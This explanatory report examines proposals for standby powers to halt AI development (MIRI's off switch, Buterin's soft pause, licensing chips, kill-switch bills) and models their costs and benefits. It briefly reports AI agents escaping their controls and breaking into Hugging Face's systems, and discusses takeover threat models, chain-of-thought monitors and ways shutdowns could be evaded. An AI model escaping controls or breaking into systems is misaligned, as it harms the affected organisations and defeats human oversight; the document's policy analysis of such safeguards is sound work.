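# Dormant AI enforcement capacity as common ground between optimists and pessimists about AI risk

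## What dormant enforcement capacity means and who the two camps are

Dormant enforcement capacity is a set of legal powers, institutions and technical means for restricting artificial intelligence, which governments would build in advance and use only when stated conditions hold. Examples include a statute that lets a regulator order a company to stop training a model, an inspectorate that knows where the large data centres are, and chips that can be disabled remotely. Proposals differ widely in scale. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has proposed giving the world the ability to impose a "soft pause", which would cut available computing power by 90–99% for one to two years. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, wants the world to be able to stop the most advanced AI work everywhere, for decades if necessary.

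MIRI calls its version an "off switch". *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from MIRI's technical governance team, defines it as the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure for shutting down sufficiently dangerous AI projects worldwide. Barnett and Scher envisage several levels, with halts of different lengths covering different activities, and ask whether a minimal version could operate inside the United States alone. Much of the technical side concerns compute, the computing power (mostly from specialised chips) used to train and run AI models. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), also from MIRI, catalogues the technical measures.

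Most advocates of dormant enforcement capacity fear that AI will cause a catastrophe, but they also offer the proposal to people who don't, arguing that anyone should want the option to stop.

### Building, triggering, using

Arguments about halting AI often treat three decisions as one. The first is whether to build the capacity to halt it, which costs something even if nobody ever uses it. The second is what should trigger its use, including what evidence would count, who would judge it, and how many false alarms society can tolerate. The third is whether to use the capacity on a particular day, given the evidence available then.

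It is consistent for a legislator to vote to give a regulator emergency powers, insist on a demanding trigger, and then vote against using the powers when somebody claims that the time has come. Barnett and Scher rely on this distinction between having the powers and using them when they write that building the capacity "does not entail shutting down immediately" and that nobody has to accept a particular assessment of the risks.

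They say much less about when to press the switch. Their agenda lists that among roughly 400 research questions, along with how to balance false positives against false negatives. They note that false alarms could be costly and that humanity loses if it presses the switch too late. They also leave open who would control the switch. Their candidates for a legitimate authority differ widely and include the US government, the UN Security Council and some coalition of states.

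The decision to build the capacity isn't fully separate from the decision to halt, either. Building takes years, by MIRI's estimate, so a government that has already done the work can act much faster than one that starts from nothing. That speed is the whole benefit of the capacity if a halt is right, but it also makes a mistaken halt easier. People who oppose a halt therefore have a stake in whether the capacity is built, and the size of that stake depends mostly on what would trigger a halt.

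### Optimists and pessimists

In this report, a pessimist is someone who thinks advanced AI has a substantial chance of causing a catastrophe unless somebody restricts it. An optimist thinks a catastrophe is unlikely or that ordinary policy can manage the danger.

This division is coarse, and some people who study the debate dislike it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) sorts opinion into three camps. The first sees AI as largely a mirage, an overhyped and perhaps unprofitable technology. The second sees it as a "normal technology", as important as steam or electricity but slow to spread through institutions, with people and organisations still in charge. The third expects AI systems to become powerful actors in their own right, possibly beyond human control. The Federation warns against reducing these views to optimism and pessimism, since the disagreement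 is about the pace and direction of the technology. That is fair as a description of beliefs, but two groups are enough for discussing a standby power, because only the third camp expects to need it.

The best-known optimists in this sense are the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who gave the normal-technology view its name. They think AI may transform the economy over decades, but they reject the idea that it is a separate and potentially superintelligent species. They have also found enough in common with some of the pessimists to write a joint essay.

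The pessimists include MIRI's staff, the AI Futures Project (a forecasting group), and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Christiano now thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months and wants a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape.

The AI Futures Project sharply shortened its timelines in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows progress. This milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather keep its automated researchers and fire all its human ones than have the world's best human team and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outdo top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Less than three months earlier,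 Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put even odds on the first milestone arriving before 2029. The largest single reason for the change was an estimate by the evaluation organisation METR that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is now progressing about twice as fast as it used to, with AI itself responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports results from the institute's regular polling of AI experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction). The institute asked them when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. It defined AGI as a commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost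 of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this before 2100. If it does happen, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, and the experts put only a 25% chance on 2039 or earlier. Together, the experts' two probabilities imply roughly a one-in-five chance by 2039.

Apart from the condition on cost, the AI Futures Project's expert-beating AI is the harder of the two to achieve, yet the pessimists expect it about two decades sooner.

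Part of the gap may exist because the Forecasting Research Institute closed its poll on 11 May 2026, half a year before METR's estimate. Some of the panel would presumably answer differently now. Before the poll closed, METR had already reported a model that could complete software tasks of up to three hours and six minutes with 80% reliability. The panel's median forecasts for the end of 2026 were between three and four hours.

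Views on timelines are also separate from views on danger. In the panel, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI to have a somewhat or very positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 42.0% of the public. Not all of these panellists are necessarily optimists about AI risk, since someone can expect a good outcome on balance and still see a real chance of disaster. The experts also gave, on average, an 11% chance that by 2040 AI's impact will rank with the rise of humans. That isn't a forecast of catastrophe, but people who believe it aren't ruling out a very large change.

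### From a forum debate to a parliamentary committee

The idea of building the capacity to stop AI development before deciding to use it goes back at least to September 2023, when the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, held a debate on whether to pause AI. Thomas Larsen, then at the Center for AI Policy, a group drafting US legislation, wrote one of the opening posts. In *Policy ideas for mitigating AI risk*, Larsen (2023) wanted the US government to build the capacity to stop dangerous AI development before a catastrophe occurred, though he said he was not advocating a pause at that point.

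Larsen argued that aligning AI, which means getting it to pursue the goals its makers intend, might well prove difficult, and that until someone manages it, the only protection is to prevent anyone from building systems capable of catastrophe. He put the chance of such systems by 2030 above 20%. He concluded that the government needed to know when AI was becoming dangerous and needed ways to slow or stop its development. These were tighter export controls on chips, tracking of large hardware, licences for the most advanced systems, and emergency powers. The emergency powers would let a regulator order a developer to stop and, if the risk were grave enough, declare a moratorium, which the President and eventually Congress could confirm. Of the four measures, only the emergency powers would go unused in a normal year.

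Larsen thought a short pause would do very little. Over six months, companies would stockpile chips and improve their algorithms, then run the training they had postponed. He thought a pause was worth having only if institutions existed that could make it last and govern what came afterwards. He therefore separated building enforcement capacity from using it because the institutions had to come first, not to win over people who thought AI was safe. Scott Alexander wrote in *Pause For Thought*, his Astral Codex Ten summary of the debate, that everyone involved already thought AI was dangerous and might even destroy the world. They still disagreed about what a pause was and whether it would help.

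MIRI reached the same idea from a more hard-line position. In its communications strategy, MIRI (2024) said its objective was to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development (work on the most advanced systems) worldwide, and that nothing less would prevent disaster. A year later, Barnett and Scher acknowledged that the consensus and political will for a halt did not exist. Their "main ask" became that humanity preserve the option to halt. They also wrote that many parties should support an off switch, including those who disagree with MIRI about catastrophic risk from misaligned AI, because the ability to monitor AI development and enforce limits on it would also help against terrorism and the spread of dangerous capabilities.

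On 26 November 2025 Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, made this case to the Canadian House of Commons committee on privacy and ethics. The member who had proposed the committee's study of AI had read about the off switch and asked him to explain it. "Branding is hard," Bourgon replied, according to the House of Commons of Canada's *Evidence* (2025). He said an off switch would mean having the technical, institutional and legal capability to impose "fairly strenuous restrictions" on the push toward superintelligence, "should there be the political will", rather than shutting down all AI development. He conceded that the will was not there yet. He was happy to keep self-driving cars, today's chatbots and AI tools for drug discovery.

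The other witness that day, the privacy lawyer Antoine Guilmain, is a useful example of a cautious optimist. One committee member sorted opinion on AI into doomers, realists and enthusiasts, and put Bourgon in the first group and Guilmain in the second. Guilmain told the committee that AI does not exist in a legal vacuum, and that lawmakers should look for gaps in existing law before adding to it. He said he was not unconcerned about superintelligence, but he could not define it, and he doubted the wisdom of a moratorium on something nobody could define. His doubt applies just as well to a trigger, since a government that can't define superintelligence will struggle to specify when to act against it.

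Like Bourgon, Anthony Aguirre asked for the capability. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, told the same committee that the more powerful an AI is, "the more it needs a reliable off-switch", according to testimony published on openparliament.ca.

### How uncontroversial is it?

MIRI's April 2026 *Summary* of the research agenda states the common ground most clearly. It says the world could pursue an off switch without agreeing that a halt is necessary, because it "seems uncontroversial" that humanity should have the means to stop a "potentially catastrophic technology" if it chose to. In the original agenda, Barnett and Scher wrote that this *should* be uncontroversial, which is a weaker claim about what people think. They also called buy-in from key decision makers the most difficult hurdle to building an off switch, and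 expected some objections to be legitimate.

Read narrowly, the claim is hard to deny, since few people would say that humanity ought to be *unable* to stop something that might destroy it. An optimist could object to "potentially catastrophic", but most would probably accept it because "potentially" makes the claim so weak. The difficulty lies in "humanity", because some particular government or group of governments would hold the capability and could misuse it. Barnett and Scher acknowledge a risk of abuse for authoritarian ends and think that careful design and multilateral enforcement can reduce it. However, when they score their four scenarios for the future of AI, they rate the risk of authoritarian lock-in as medium both under an off switch followed by a halt and under the present light-touch approach. They rate the off switch as much safer on loss of control, misuse and war, but lock-in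 may be what an optimist worries about most.

MIRI considers a global halt the only sufficient response to the present situation, and the off switch the place to start if a halt isn't politically feasible. In the best path MIRI describes, humanity builds the off switch and then "likely uses it" to stop frontier development for a long time. MIRI wouldn't necessarily wait for a disaster, because nobody can count on a warning before the calamity, and it says the international community might therefore choose to act sooner. It has also drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, where Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose terms that would halt dangerous advances while preserving access to current, safe applications.

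None of this is hidden, and an advocate's hopes don't make a proposal bad. The optimists would still have their say when the decision to use the switch came up. But they have some reason to be wary of the trigger. In Bourgon's testimony, as in the agenda, political will triggers the restrictions, which in effect lets those in power use the capacity when they decide to. Neither makes the trigger a stated condition, such as a measured capability or a confirmed escape of an AI system. An optimist might agree to build something that only strong evidence could activate, but refuse if a frightened majority, or a government with other motives, could activate it.

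In 2023 Larsen wanted the capacity but not a pause. He later co-wrote *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario of rapid AI progress. Three of his co-authors on the scenario signed the November 2026 forecast, and Lifland and colleagues now call it "incredibly urgent" to pause or substantially slow frontier development. Nobody has finished building the capacity, and an optimist who agrees to it today would be building it alongside people who want to use it immediately.

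So an optimist can accept MIRI's sentence about what humanity should be able to do and still reject the proposal. Maintaining the ability to halt AI takes money and reduces privacy, security and freedom even in years when nobody halts anything, and someone might use the power without the emergency that justified it. Are these burdens and this risk small enough to be acceptable to someone who expects never to need the capacity?

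## What would be built, and which parts can stay switched off

The yearly cost of unused enforcement capacity depends on how much of it has to be kept running. An emergency statute can go unused for decades without burdening anyone, but a register of AI chips soon becomes useless if nobody updates it.

Most designs work by controlling chips. The most advanced models need very large numbers of them, and only a few dozen highly advanced factories make them, so governments have something physical to find and control. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, likewise argues in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (2026) that people can stop AI but need to target the chips.

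To stop dangerous work, a government needs information about who has the chips and what the models can do, legal authority to intervene, an institution that decides when to intervene, and a technical means of stopping the work. For the most part, the authority and the shutdown tools can lie dormant while tracking, inspection and reporting run all the time. The exceptions are the shutdown tools that need the least surveillance, which are always running, and restrictions on who can get hold of powerful models, which have to start before any trigger.

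### Information

In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and their MIRI colleague David Abecassis list 35 measures that could contribute to a halt. Five concern the location of chips. Manufacturers and distributors could report where they ship chips, including those they have already sold. Inspectors could visit data centres periodically to count the chips, or governments could keep inspectors or tamper-resistant cameras there permanently. Governments could require owners to keep their chips in a small number of registered data centres. Hardware built into the chips could also report their location.

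On an ordinary day, this produces only an up-to-date list. After the trigger, officials use the list to find what they must shut down, and they keep inspecting to make sure nobody secretly starts again.

A government that waited until it needed the list would probably struggle to compile it. Sales records would help, but they show only the first buyer, and owners move and resell their chips. The number of chips to find is also growing fast. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis cite forecasts, made in 2025 or earlier, of a tenfold increase in AI computing power within two years and a hundredfold increase by 2030. They want international tracking to begin soon because delay will make it harder.

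Under a halfway version, the law would require sellers to keep detailed records but to hand them over only after the trigger. This would intrude less on privacy, because officials would not hold the records in normal times. But officials would not have checked the records either, and might spend the first weeks of an emergency finding out which entries were wrong.

Gathering information about models is harder to postpone, because the trigger may depend on it. Suppose a law lets the government halt training once a model can copy itself onto other computers and keep running without human help, which evaluators call autonomous replication. Someone then has to test every new model for this ability, or a model could acquire it without anyone noticing. The tests and the checks on them have to be in place before the trigger is met. Companies could run the tests and report the results, outside evaluators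 could repeat the tests, and employees could use protected channels to expose false reports.

A disaster is the only trigger that needs no monitoring. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis describe such a plan, "Last-minute Wake-up", in which world leaders do little until AI has caused substantial harm, then deal with the emergency and set up worldwide monitoring of compute. An optimist might like a disaster trigger because it costs the least to keep in place and should produce few false alarms, but pessimists will reply that some disasters leave nobody able to respond.

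Officials also need to know more if the halt is selective. To switch off every large data centre, they need little more than the addresses. To stop companies from training new models while hospitals and businesses keep using existing ones, they need to know what the chips are doing. The monitoring equipment could stay off until the trigger, provided someone had installed and tested it beforehand. A blunt halt therefore requires less preparation than a selective one, but does more damage if the alarm is false.

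### Legal authority

Legal authority is the easiest part to keep dormant. Emergency powers like the ones Larsen proposed would have no effect until they were triggered, except perhaps to make companies a little more careful.

It is unclear how much of this authority already exists. Barnett and Scher ask whether a US president could halt AI development tomorrow, and under which legal powers, but leave the question for future research. They also ask which components governments must develop well in advance and which they could put in place at short notice. Legislation may belong partly in the second group, since frightened legislatures can act fast. The better reason to write the law early is that legislators are more likely to include limits, appeals and an expiry date when they aren't panicking.

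A dormant law can go out of date. In *d/acc* (2025), the essay that sets out the soft pause, Buterin discusses SB-1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety testing of models costing more than $100 million to train. He came to think its drafters had fitted it too closely to the technology of the day. The Chinese model DeepSeek V3 reached state-of-the-art quality on about $6 million of training, and newer models were shifting the cost from training to everyday running. An emergency law with that threshold, left unrevised, might have missed the systems its drafters were worried about. Somebody has to revise the definitions every year or two, at a small cost.

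Some of the laws that support a halt can't be dormant. A duty to report a model's capabilities applies from the day it comes into force. The same would be true of the main duty in the AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill before the US Congress. The bill would require developers of advanced AI to maintain the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their products, according to Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* (September 2026). Developers would have to maintain that ability every day, even if they only shut down their products in an emergency.

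### The body that decides

After the trigger, some institution has to judge whether the stated condition holds, choose how severe the halt should be, order it, and later decide when to lift it. Barnett and Scher ask which existing US agencies could do this, what a clear chain of command would look like, and whether an international version would need a new body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

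A committee that met only in emergencies could make the final decision, but it would need a permanent staff to read the evaluations, keep the thresholds current and notice when something had gone wrong.

OpenAI has something like this on a small scale. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, the company overhauled its emergency response after AI agents escaped their controls and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An AI monitor now reads the agents' written reasoning as they work and alerts staff when one seems to be acting dangerously. The staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. The monitor runs continuously and somebody is always on call, although pauses are rare.

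The 30-minute rule also establishes in advance that the work stops when nobody is sure. A government would likewise have to decide before an emergency what to do when nobody is sure. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, similarly told Hall that companies have "no prayer" of making a kill switch work without the right policies.

The institution also has to pay to secure the shutdown tool, even in years when nobody uses it. Barnett and Scher worry about power grabs, hackers, and a misaligned AI that shuts off other AI systems. The more machines a single order can stop, the more attractive it is to steal the ability to give that order.

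### Ways of stopping the work

The technical means to shut down one data centre already exist. "You literally unplug a cable," Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Hall. He thinks a local cutoff is probably trivial and a global one almost impossible. Governments could also close the factories that make advanced chips, and rival countries could confirm the closure from satellite images and electricity use.

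Both methods are fully dormant because they require no new equipment in ordinary times, only a plan and perhaps a drill. But officials can unplug only the data centres they know about, so they need to keep a register up to date. For an AI that has spread to personal computers, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis offer only ideas for research, such as shutting down parts of the electrical grid, and they don't know whether any would work.

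The alternative is a chip that stops by itself. Engineers would give it a hardware-enabled mechanism, a built-in feature that can report on or limit how people use the chip. The chip could run until it receives an order to stop, but then someone could try to block the order, for example by disconnecting the chip from the internet. Or the chip could run only while it keeps receiving permission, in which case disconnecting it would make it stop.

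The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed the permission version in 2024. Its "secure, governable" chips would need what it called an operating license, and an official could stop the chips by not renewing it. According to Axios, countries with access to cutting-edge chips would have to coordinate to put the mechanism in every such chip, since buyers could otherwise get unrestricted ones elsewhere.

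More than two years later, this is still mostly a proposal. Axios reports that versions of the technology exist, but CNAS says they need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, told Hall that an AI kill switch is "a little bit more of an aspiration than a reality". His own suggestion, which is close to the CNAS design, is that every data-centre chip should stop working unless it receives a signal each minute.

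The kill switches that companies describe in 2026 work mainly through software. Salesforce's MuleSoft has a product that cuts off an AI agent's credentials and can halt anything from a single request to a customer's whole account. It is useful against a misbehaving agent, but a government can't use it to stop someone else's training run.

### Buterin's soft pause

The soft pause is an operating licence for all the world's industrial AI hardware. In *d/acc*, Buterin presents it as a more advanced way of cutting compute than making owners register their hardware or verifying where it is.

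1. Manufacturers put a small trusted chip into every piece of industrial-scale AI hardware they produce. Consumer machines don't get one.
2. Once a week, the trusted chip checks for cryptographic signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of which has no military affiliation.
3. If all three signatures are there, the hardware can keep running. If any of them is missing, it stops.
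4. The same signatures work on every device, so the three bodies can't in practice authorise one machine without authorising all of them. As an optional extra, the hardware could demand proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, a public ledger, where everybody could see them.

To start a pause, one of the bodies withholds its signature.

Buterin wants the ability to slow down if systems close to superintelligence start doing things that risk catastrophe. He argues that compute has strongly affected quality across several generations of AI, so controlling hardware should still work if people change how they build models. He thinks cutting compute by 90–99% could decide a fast contest between a runaway AI and the people trying to stop it.

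He also chose the design for its fairness. He thinks militaries are the most likely to cause a superintelligence disaster, and expects governments to exempt their own armed forces from any safety law. An all-or-nothing signature makes exemptions difficult. It also avoids the attitude he sees in export controls, where one side trusts itself and restricts the other. He also sees an advantage in requiring each machine to go online every week, because the inconvenience would make people resist any attempt to extend the scheme to their laptops.

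In an ordinary week, the signatures arrive and developers carry on, which is why Buterin says that merely having the capability "would cause little harm to developers". That is plausible while the signatures keep arriving, but all three bodies must sign, so any one of them can stop the world's industrial AI, whether on purpose or because of a lost key, a cyberattack or a political quarrel. Suppose each body independently fails to sign in one week out of a thousand. With 156 signatures needed each year, the chance of at least one accidental halt in a year is 1 − 0.999¹⁵⁶, or about 14%. If two signatures out of three were enough, the chance would fall to about 1 in 6,400, but a single worried body could no longer start a pause. Developers would probably accept the chip much more readily under the looser rule.

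The weekly interval is also a compromise. The hardware could run for up to a week after a body decides to stop it, which hardly matters in a slowdown of one to two years but could be far too long if an AI system is attacking something. With Nitzberg's one-minute signal, the chips would stop almost at once, but an interruption of a minute or two would also stop them.

The scheme would also take time to become fully effective, because the chips already in use have no such mechanism. If computing power grew tenfold in two years, as in the forecast that MIRI's researchers cite, and every new industrial machine carried the trusted chip, older machines would then provide a tenth of the total. A pause would cut industrial compute by 90%, or by 99% after hundredfold growth. These cuts match Buterin's target, but only if every manufacturer joins at the start. Each year of delay adds more machines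 that nobody can pause.

The pause is dormant, but the mechanism behind it is always on, because three institutions have to authorise the world's AI hardware every week. The scheme needs much less information, though. Nobody has to know where a fitted machine is or what it is computing, and Buterin thinks random inspections would be enough to verify the system. The always-on part becomes control of factories and signing keys instead of surveillance of users. Someone who fears government snooping might prefer that, although it means accepting a kind of backdoor in the hardware. Somebody still has to watch the models so that the three institutions know when to stop signing.

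Buterin would choose the soft pause only if he were convinced that the world needed something more "muscular" than liability rules, under which victims could sue the users, providers or developers of an AI system that causes harm. He calls both liability and the pause "temporary stopgaps", since whatever is possible on a supercomputer today will probably be possible on a laptop in five years. The scheme leaves out consumer hardware, so a pause wouldn't stop it from catching up. It would give people a year or two to work on defences against cyberattacks, engineered diseases and manipulation. Buterin says that a year in "wartime mode" can be worth a hundred years of complacent work.

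On 17 December 2025, almost a year after the essay, Buterin defended the idea on X in response to Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a moratorium on building large AI data centres. *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call* (Basu, 2025) reports that he thought it would be better to build a "pause button" for use if the risks became more acute. He again wanted policymakers to distinguish the very largest clusters from consumer hardware, as ChainCatcher's *Vitalik responds to the controversy over the suspension of AI center construction* (2025) also reported.

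Senator Bernie Sanders's idea became a bill in March 2026, according to his office's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. A moratorium mainly restricts new construction, and does so immediately, whether or not AI proves dangerous, while existing data centres keep running. The soft pause would allow construction to continue but could shut down most of what companies have built. For an optimist, the soft pause is clearly less burdensome, provided nobody triggers it by mistake.

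Buterin may no longer see them as alternatives. In November 2026, *Crypto Bubble Check* reported that Buterin backed slowing the race to build AI data centres (Francis, 2026).

### Restrictions that can't wait for a trigger

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. Once a developer releases a model's weights, or a thief steals the weights of a secret model, nobody can recall the copies. A government can wait until an emergency to switch off a data centre, but it can't undo a release that has already happened.

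Barnett, Scher and Abecassis conclude that most plans for a halt need good security for model weights and limits on open release, because widespread copies could make control impossible. They also list protection for algorithmic secrets, since better algorithms let people do more with fewer chips. Barnett and Scher ask how much proliferation would make an off switch unworkable. They suggest that one test for whether developers may release a model is whether the world could still implement an off switch afterwards.

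A developer that gives up an open release today to keep a future halt feasible loses the benefits of that release immediately, as do the people who would have used the model. This is a bigger request than building enforcement capacity now and using it later. Limits on algorithmic research are easier to postpone. MIRI's researchers include a ban on such research in their plan for a late awakening, so a government could write the rules now and apply them only during a halt.

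How much proliferation matters depends on what the halt is for. MIRI wants to be able to stop dangerous AI for decades, and freely available weights could defeat that. The soft pause is less vulnerable because it is meant to slow only the largest systems for a year or two, and Buterin accepts that people will keep using small machines. He also wants more openness. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* reported on 5 December 2026 that he had argued in an essay that public weights reduce the advantage of closed laboratories and give more people access to defensive tools. He would combine them with distributed defences, cryptographic checks and cross-border oversight. Buterin and MIRI could therefore agree on what to put in a chip but disagree about whether anyone should publish the next powerful model.

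### How ready the parts are

In July 2025, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis graded the technological readiness of all 35 measures. They graded 15 "high", meaning there are no technological hurdles; 12 "medium", meaning real-world use would take significant effort; and 8 "low", meaning there are no working prototypes and important aspects remain undefined. They call these estimates preliminary.

The high grades went mostly to things governments already know how to do, such as tracking shipments, inspecting data centres, requiring reports and spying. Medium grades went to securing model weights, concentrating chips in declared data centres and defining capability thresholds. The items graded low include chips that report their location, chips that limit their own use, and checks that new chips contain the right mechanisms. Self-limiting chips got a low grade even though Axios reported that versions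 already exist. The likely explanation is that engineers have some of the components, but nobody has a complete system that would withstand a determined owner.

The grades cover only technology. Espionage gets a high grade, and so does tracking the location and affiliation of key researchers, although many people would find that tracking the most offensive item on the list.

Much of the capacity could not stay switched off if it were built now. Unplugging data centres and closing chip factories are ready to use and can stay dormant until needed, but most of the other ready measures have to run all the time. The licensing chips that could replace much of the surveillance are not ready. A government that started now would therefore have to begin with registers, inspections and reports, and hope to relax some of them once better hardware arrived. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis argue that waiting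 until dangerous AI had been released would require much more invasive regulation, if regulating it were possible at all.

The readiness grades in the table come from *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*. The last column is an inference from who would have to do the work or go without something.

| Part | Always on or dormant | Readiness (July 2025) | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
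| Records of chip shipments | Always on | High | Chip makers and distributors |
| Data-centre inspections | Always on, though visits can be periodic | High | Data-centre owners and taxpayers |
| Reports and tests of model capabilities | Always on | High | Developers and taxpayers |
| Emergency legal powers | Dormant, with regular revision | High for compute thresholds, medium for capability thresholds | Legislators and regulators; developers if used |
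| Deciding body | Decision dormant; staff and security always on | No grade | Taxpayers in participating countries |
| Cutting off a data centre | Dormant | High | Owners and customers, only if used |
| Closing chip factories | Dormant | High | Chip makers and buyers, only if used |
| Operating licence or soft pause | Halt dormant; permission always on | Low | Chip makers and buyers; all users if permission fails |
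| Security for model weights | Always on | Medium | Developers |
| Limits on open release | Always on | High | Developers and users of open-weight models |

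## The insurance argument, worked through with numbers

People insure their houses without expecting a fire. Advocates of dormant enforcement capacity ask optimists to think about AI in the same way. They argue that because the premium is small and the possible loss is enormous, the capacity is worth buying even for someone who thinks the loss unlikely. Whether they are right depends on the size of the premium, the size of the loss and its probability, so it helps to put numbers on all three.

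Enforcement capacity is more like a fire brigade than an insurance policy, because it is meant to reduce the loss, not compensate anyone afterwards. Unlike an insurance policy, it also carries the danger that the people in charge might use it against something that poses no threat.

### The rule

Suppose a government is deciding whether to build the capacity and maintain it for ten years. The decision depends on seven quantities:

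- *p*, the chance that the emergency happens in those ten years
- *L*, the loss if it happens and nobody has prepared
- *e*, the share of that loss that readiness averts
- *U*, the cost of rightful use, meaning the damage from halting AI when the emergency is real
- *c*, the standing cost, including lost privacy, security and freedom if anybody can put a price on them
- *m*, the chance of wrongful use
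- *H*, the harm that wrongful use does

Without the capacity, the expected loss is *pL*. With it, society pays *c* for certain and expects to lose *mH* through wrongful use. If the emergency comes, society also pays *U* for the halt and still suffers the part of the loss that readiness fails to avert, (1 − *e*)*L*. The expected total is *c* + *mH* + *p*[(1 − *e*)*L* + *U*]. Building is worthwhile if this total is less than *pL*, which simplifies to:

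*p*(*eL* − *U*) > *c* + *mH*

The left side is what society expects to save by being ready, minus the cost of the halt. The right side is what it expects to pay whether or not the emergency comes.

The rule counts a dollar lost in a catastrophe the same as a dollar spent in an ordinary year, whereas most people who buy insurance will pay extra to avoid a ruinous loss. Allowing for that would strengthen the case for building the capacity. The rule also assumes that having the capacity doesn't change *p*. Developers might take more risks if they believed somebody could always stop them, or fewer if they feared a regulator would.

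### An example

The following illustrative figures cover ten years, with amounts in billions of dollars. Suppose the loss is 100,000 ($100 trillion) and readiness averts a tenth of it. A halt costs 2,000 whether or not it is justified, so *U* and *H* are both 2,000. The standing cost is 20, or $2 billion a year, and the chance of wrongful use is 1%.

If the emergency comes, readiness averts 10,000 of the loss, which leaves society 8,000 better off after paying for the halt. The standing cost is 20 and the expected loss from wrongful use is another 20, for a total of 40. Readiness therefore breaks even when *p*, the probability of the emergency, is 40/8,000, or 0.5%. A pessimist who puts that probability at 10% expects to save 800 for an outlay of 40 and accepts, while an optimist who puts it at 0.1% expects to save only 8 and refuses.

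If the chance of wrongful use rises to 20%, the right side rises to 420 and the break-even point to 5.25%. The pessimist still accepts, but someone who puts the danger at 3% now refuses. If instead the standing cost is 4 and the chance of wrongful use is 0.1%, the break-even point falls to 0.075% and the optimist also accepts, but only just.

| Version | Standing cost | Chance of wrongful use | Break-even *p* | Expected gain at *p* = 10% | Expected gain at *p* = 0.1% |
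|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 20 | 1% | 0.5% | 760 | −32 |
| Wrongful use likely | 20 | 20% | 5.25% | 380 | −412 |
| Cheaper and better guarded | 4 | 0.1% | 0.075% | 794 | 2 |

In the starting case, one percentage point of wrongful-use risk adds as much expected cost as maintaining the capacity for ten years. Even if maintenance cost nothing, the break-even point would fall only to 0.25%, and the optimist would still refuse. An advocate who calls the capacity cheap has to show both that its budget is small and that wrongful use is unlikely.

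Setting *H* at 2,000 also assumes that a wrongful halt does only economic damage. Someone who fears that a government would use the switch to entrench itself could reasonably put *H* as high as *L*. With a 1% chance of wrongful use, the break-even point would then be 12.75%, so even the pessimist, at 10%, would refuse.

A higher cost of halting raises both *U* and *H*. If a halt cost 6,000 instead of 2,000, the break-even point would rise from 0.5% to 2%. Halting AI will presumably become more expensive as hospitals, banks and governments come to depend on it, so the same capacity could be worth buying now but not in ten years.

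The result is also sensitive to *e*. If readiness averted 3% of the loss instead of 10%, the break-even point would be 4%. If it averted only 2%, the halt would cost as much as it saved, and the capacity would not be worth having at any value of *p*. A pessimist who is sure disaster is coming but doubts that a halt would work therefore has no more reason to pay for the capacity than the optimist has.

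A stricter trigger lowers *m*, but it usually lowers *e* as well, because a halt can begin only after more of the damage is done. In the version where wrongful use is likely, if a stricter trigger cuts *m* from 20% to 1% but halves *e* to 5%, the break-even point drops from 5.25% to about 1.3%, so someone who puts the danger at 2% now accepts. The pessimist at 10% still accepts but is worse off, with an expected gain of 260 instead of 380. Where wrongful use was already unlikely, a stricter trigger can raise the break-even point. For example, cutting *m* from 1% to 0.1% while halving *e* would raise it from 0.5% to about 0.7%.

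### A published calculation

The Stanford economist Charles Jones does a related calculation with real figures in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts from the roughly $10 million at which US agencies value an American life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's economic output per person.

He then multiplies three numbers to find how much to spend relative to consumption. The value of a remaining life is about 180 times a year's consumption. The risk is 1%. Spending is only weakly effective, so raising it by 1% cuts the risk by 0.01% of its size. The product, 180 × 1% × 0.01, is 1.8%, so spending nearly 2% of national income on reducing the danger could be justified. In a fuller model, at least 1% of GDP a year is worth spending in most of his scenarios, and the average across his simulations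 is above 8%, even though he places no value on future generations. The exceptions are mostly scenarios where the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it.

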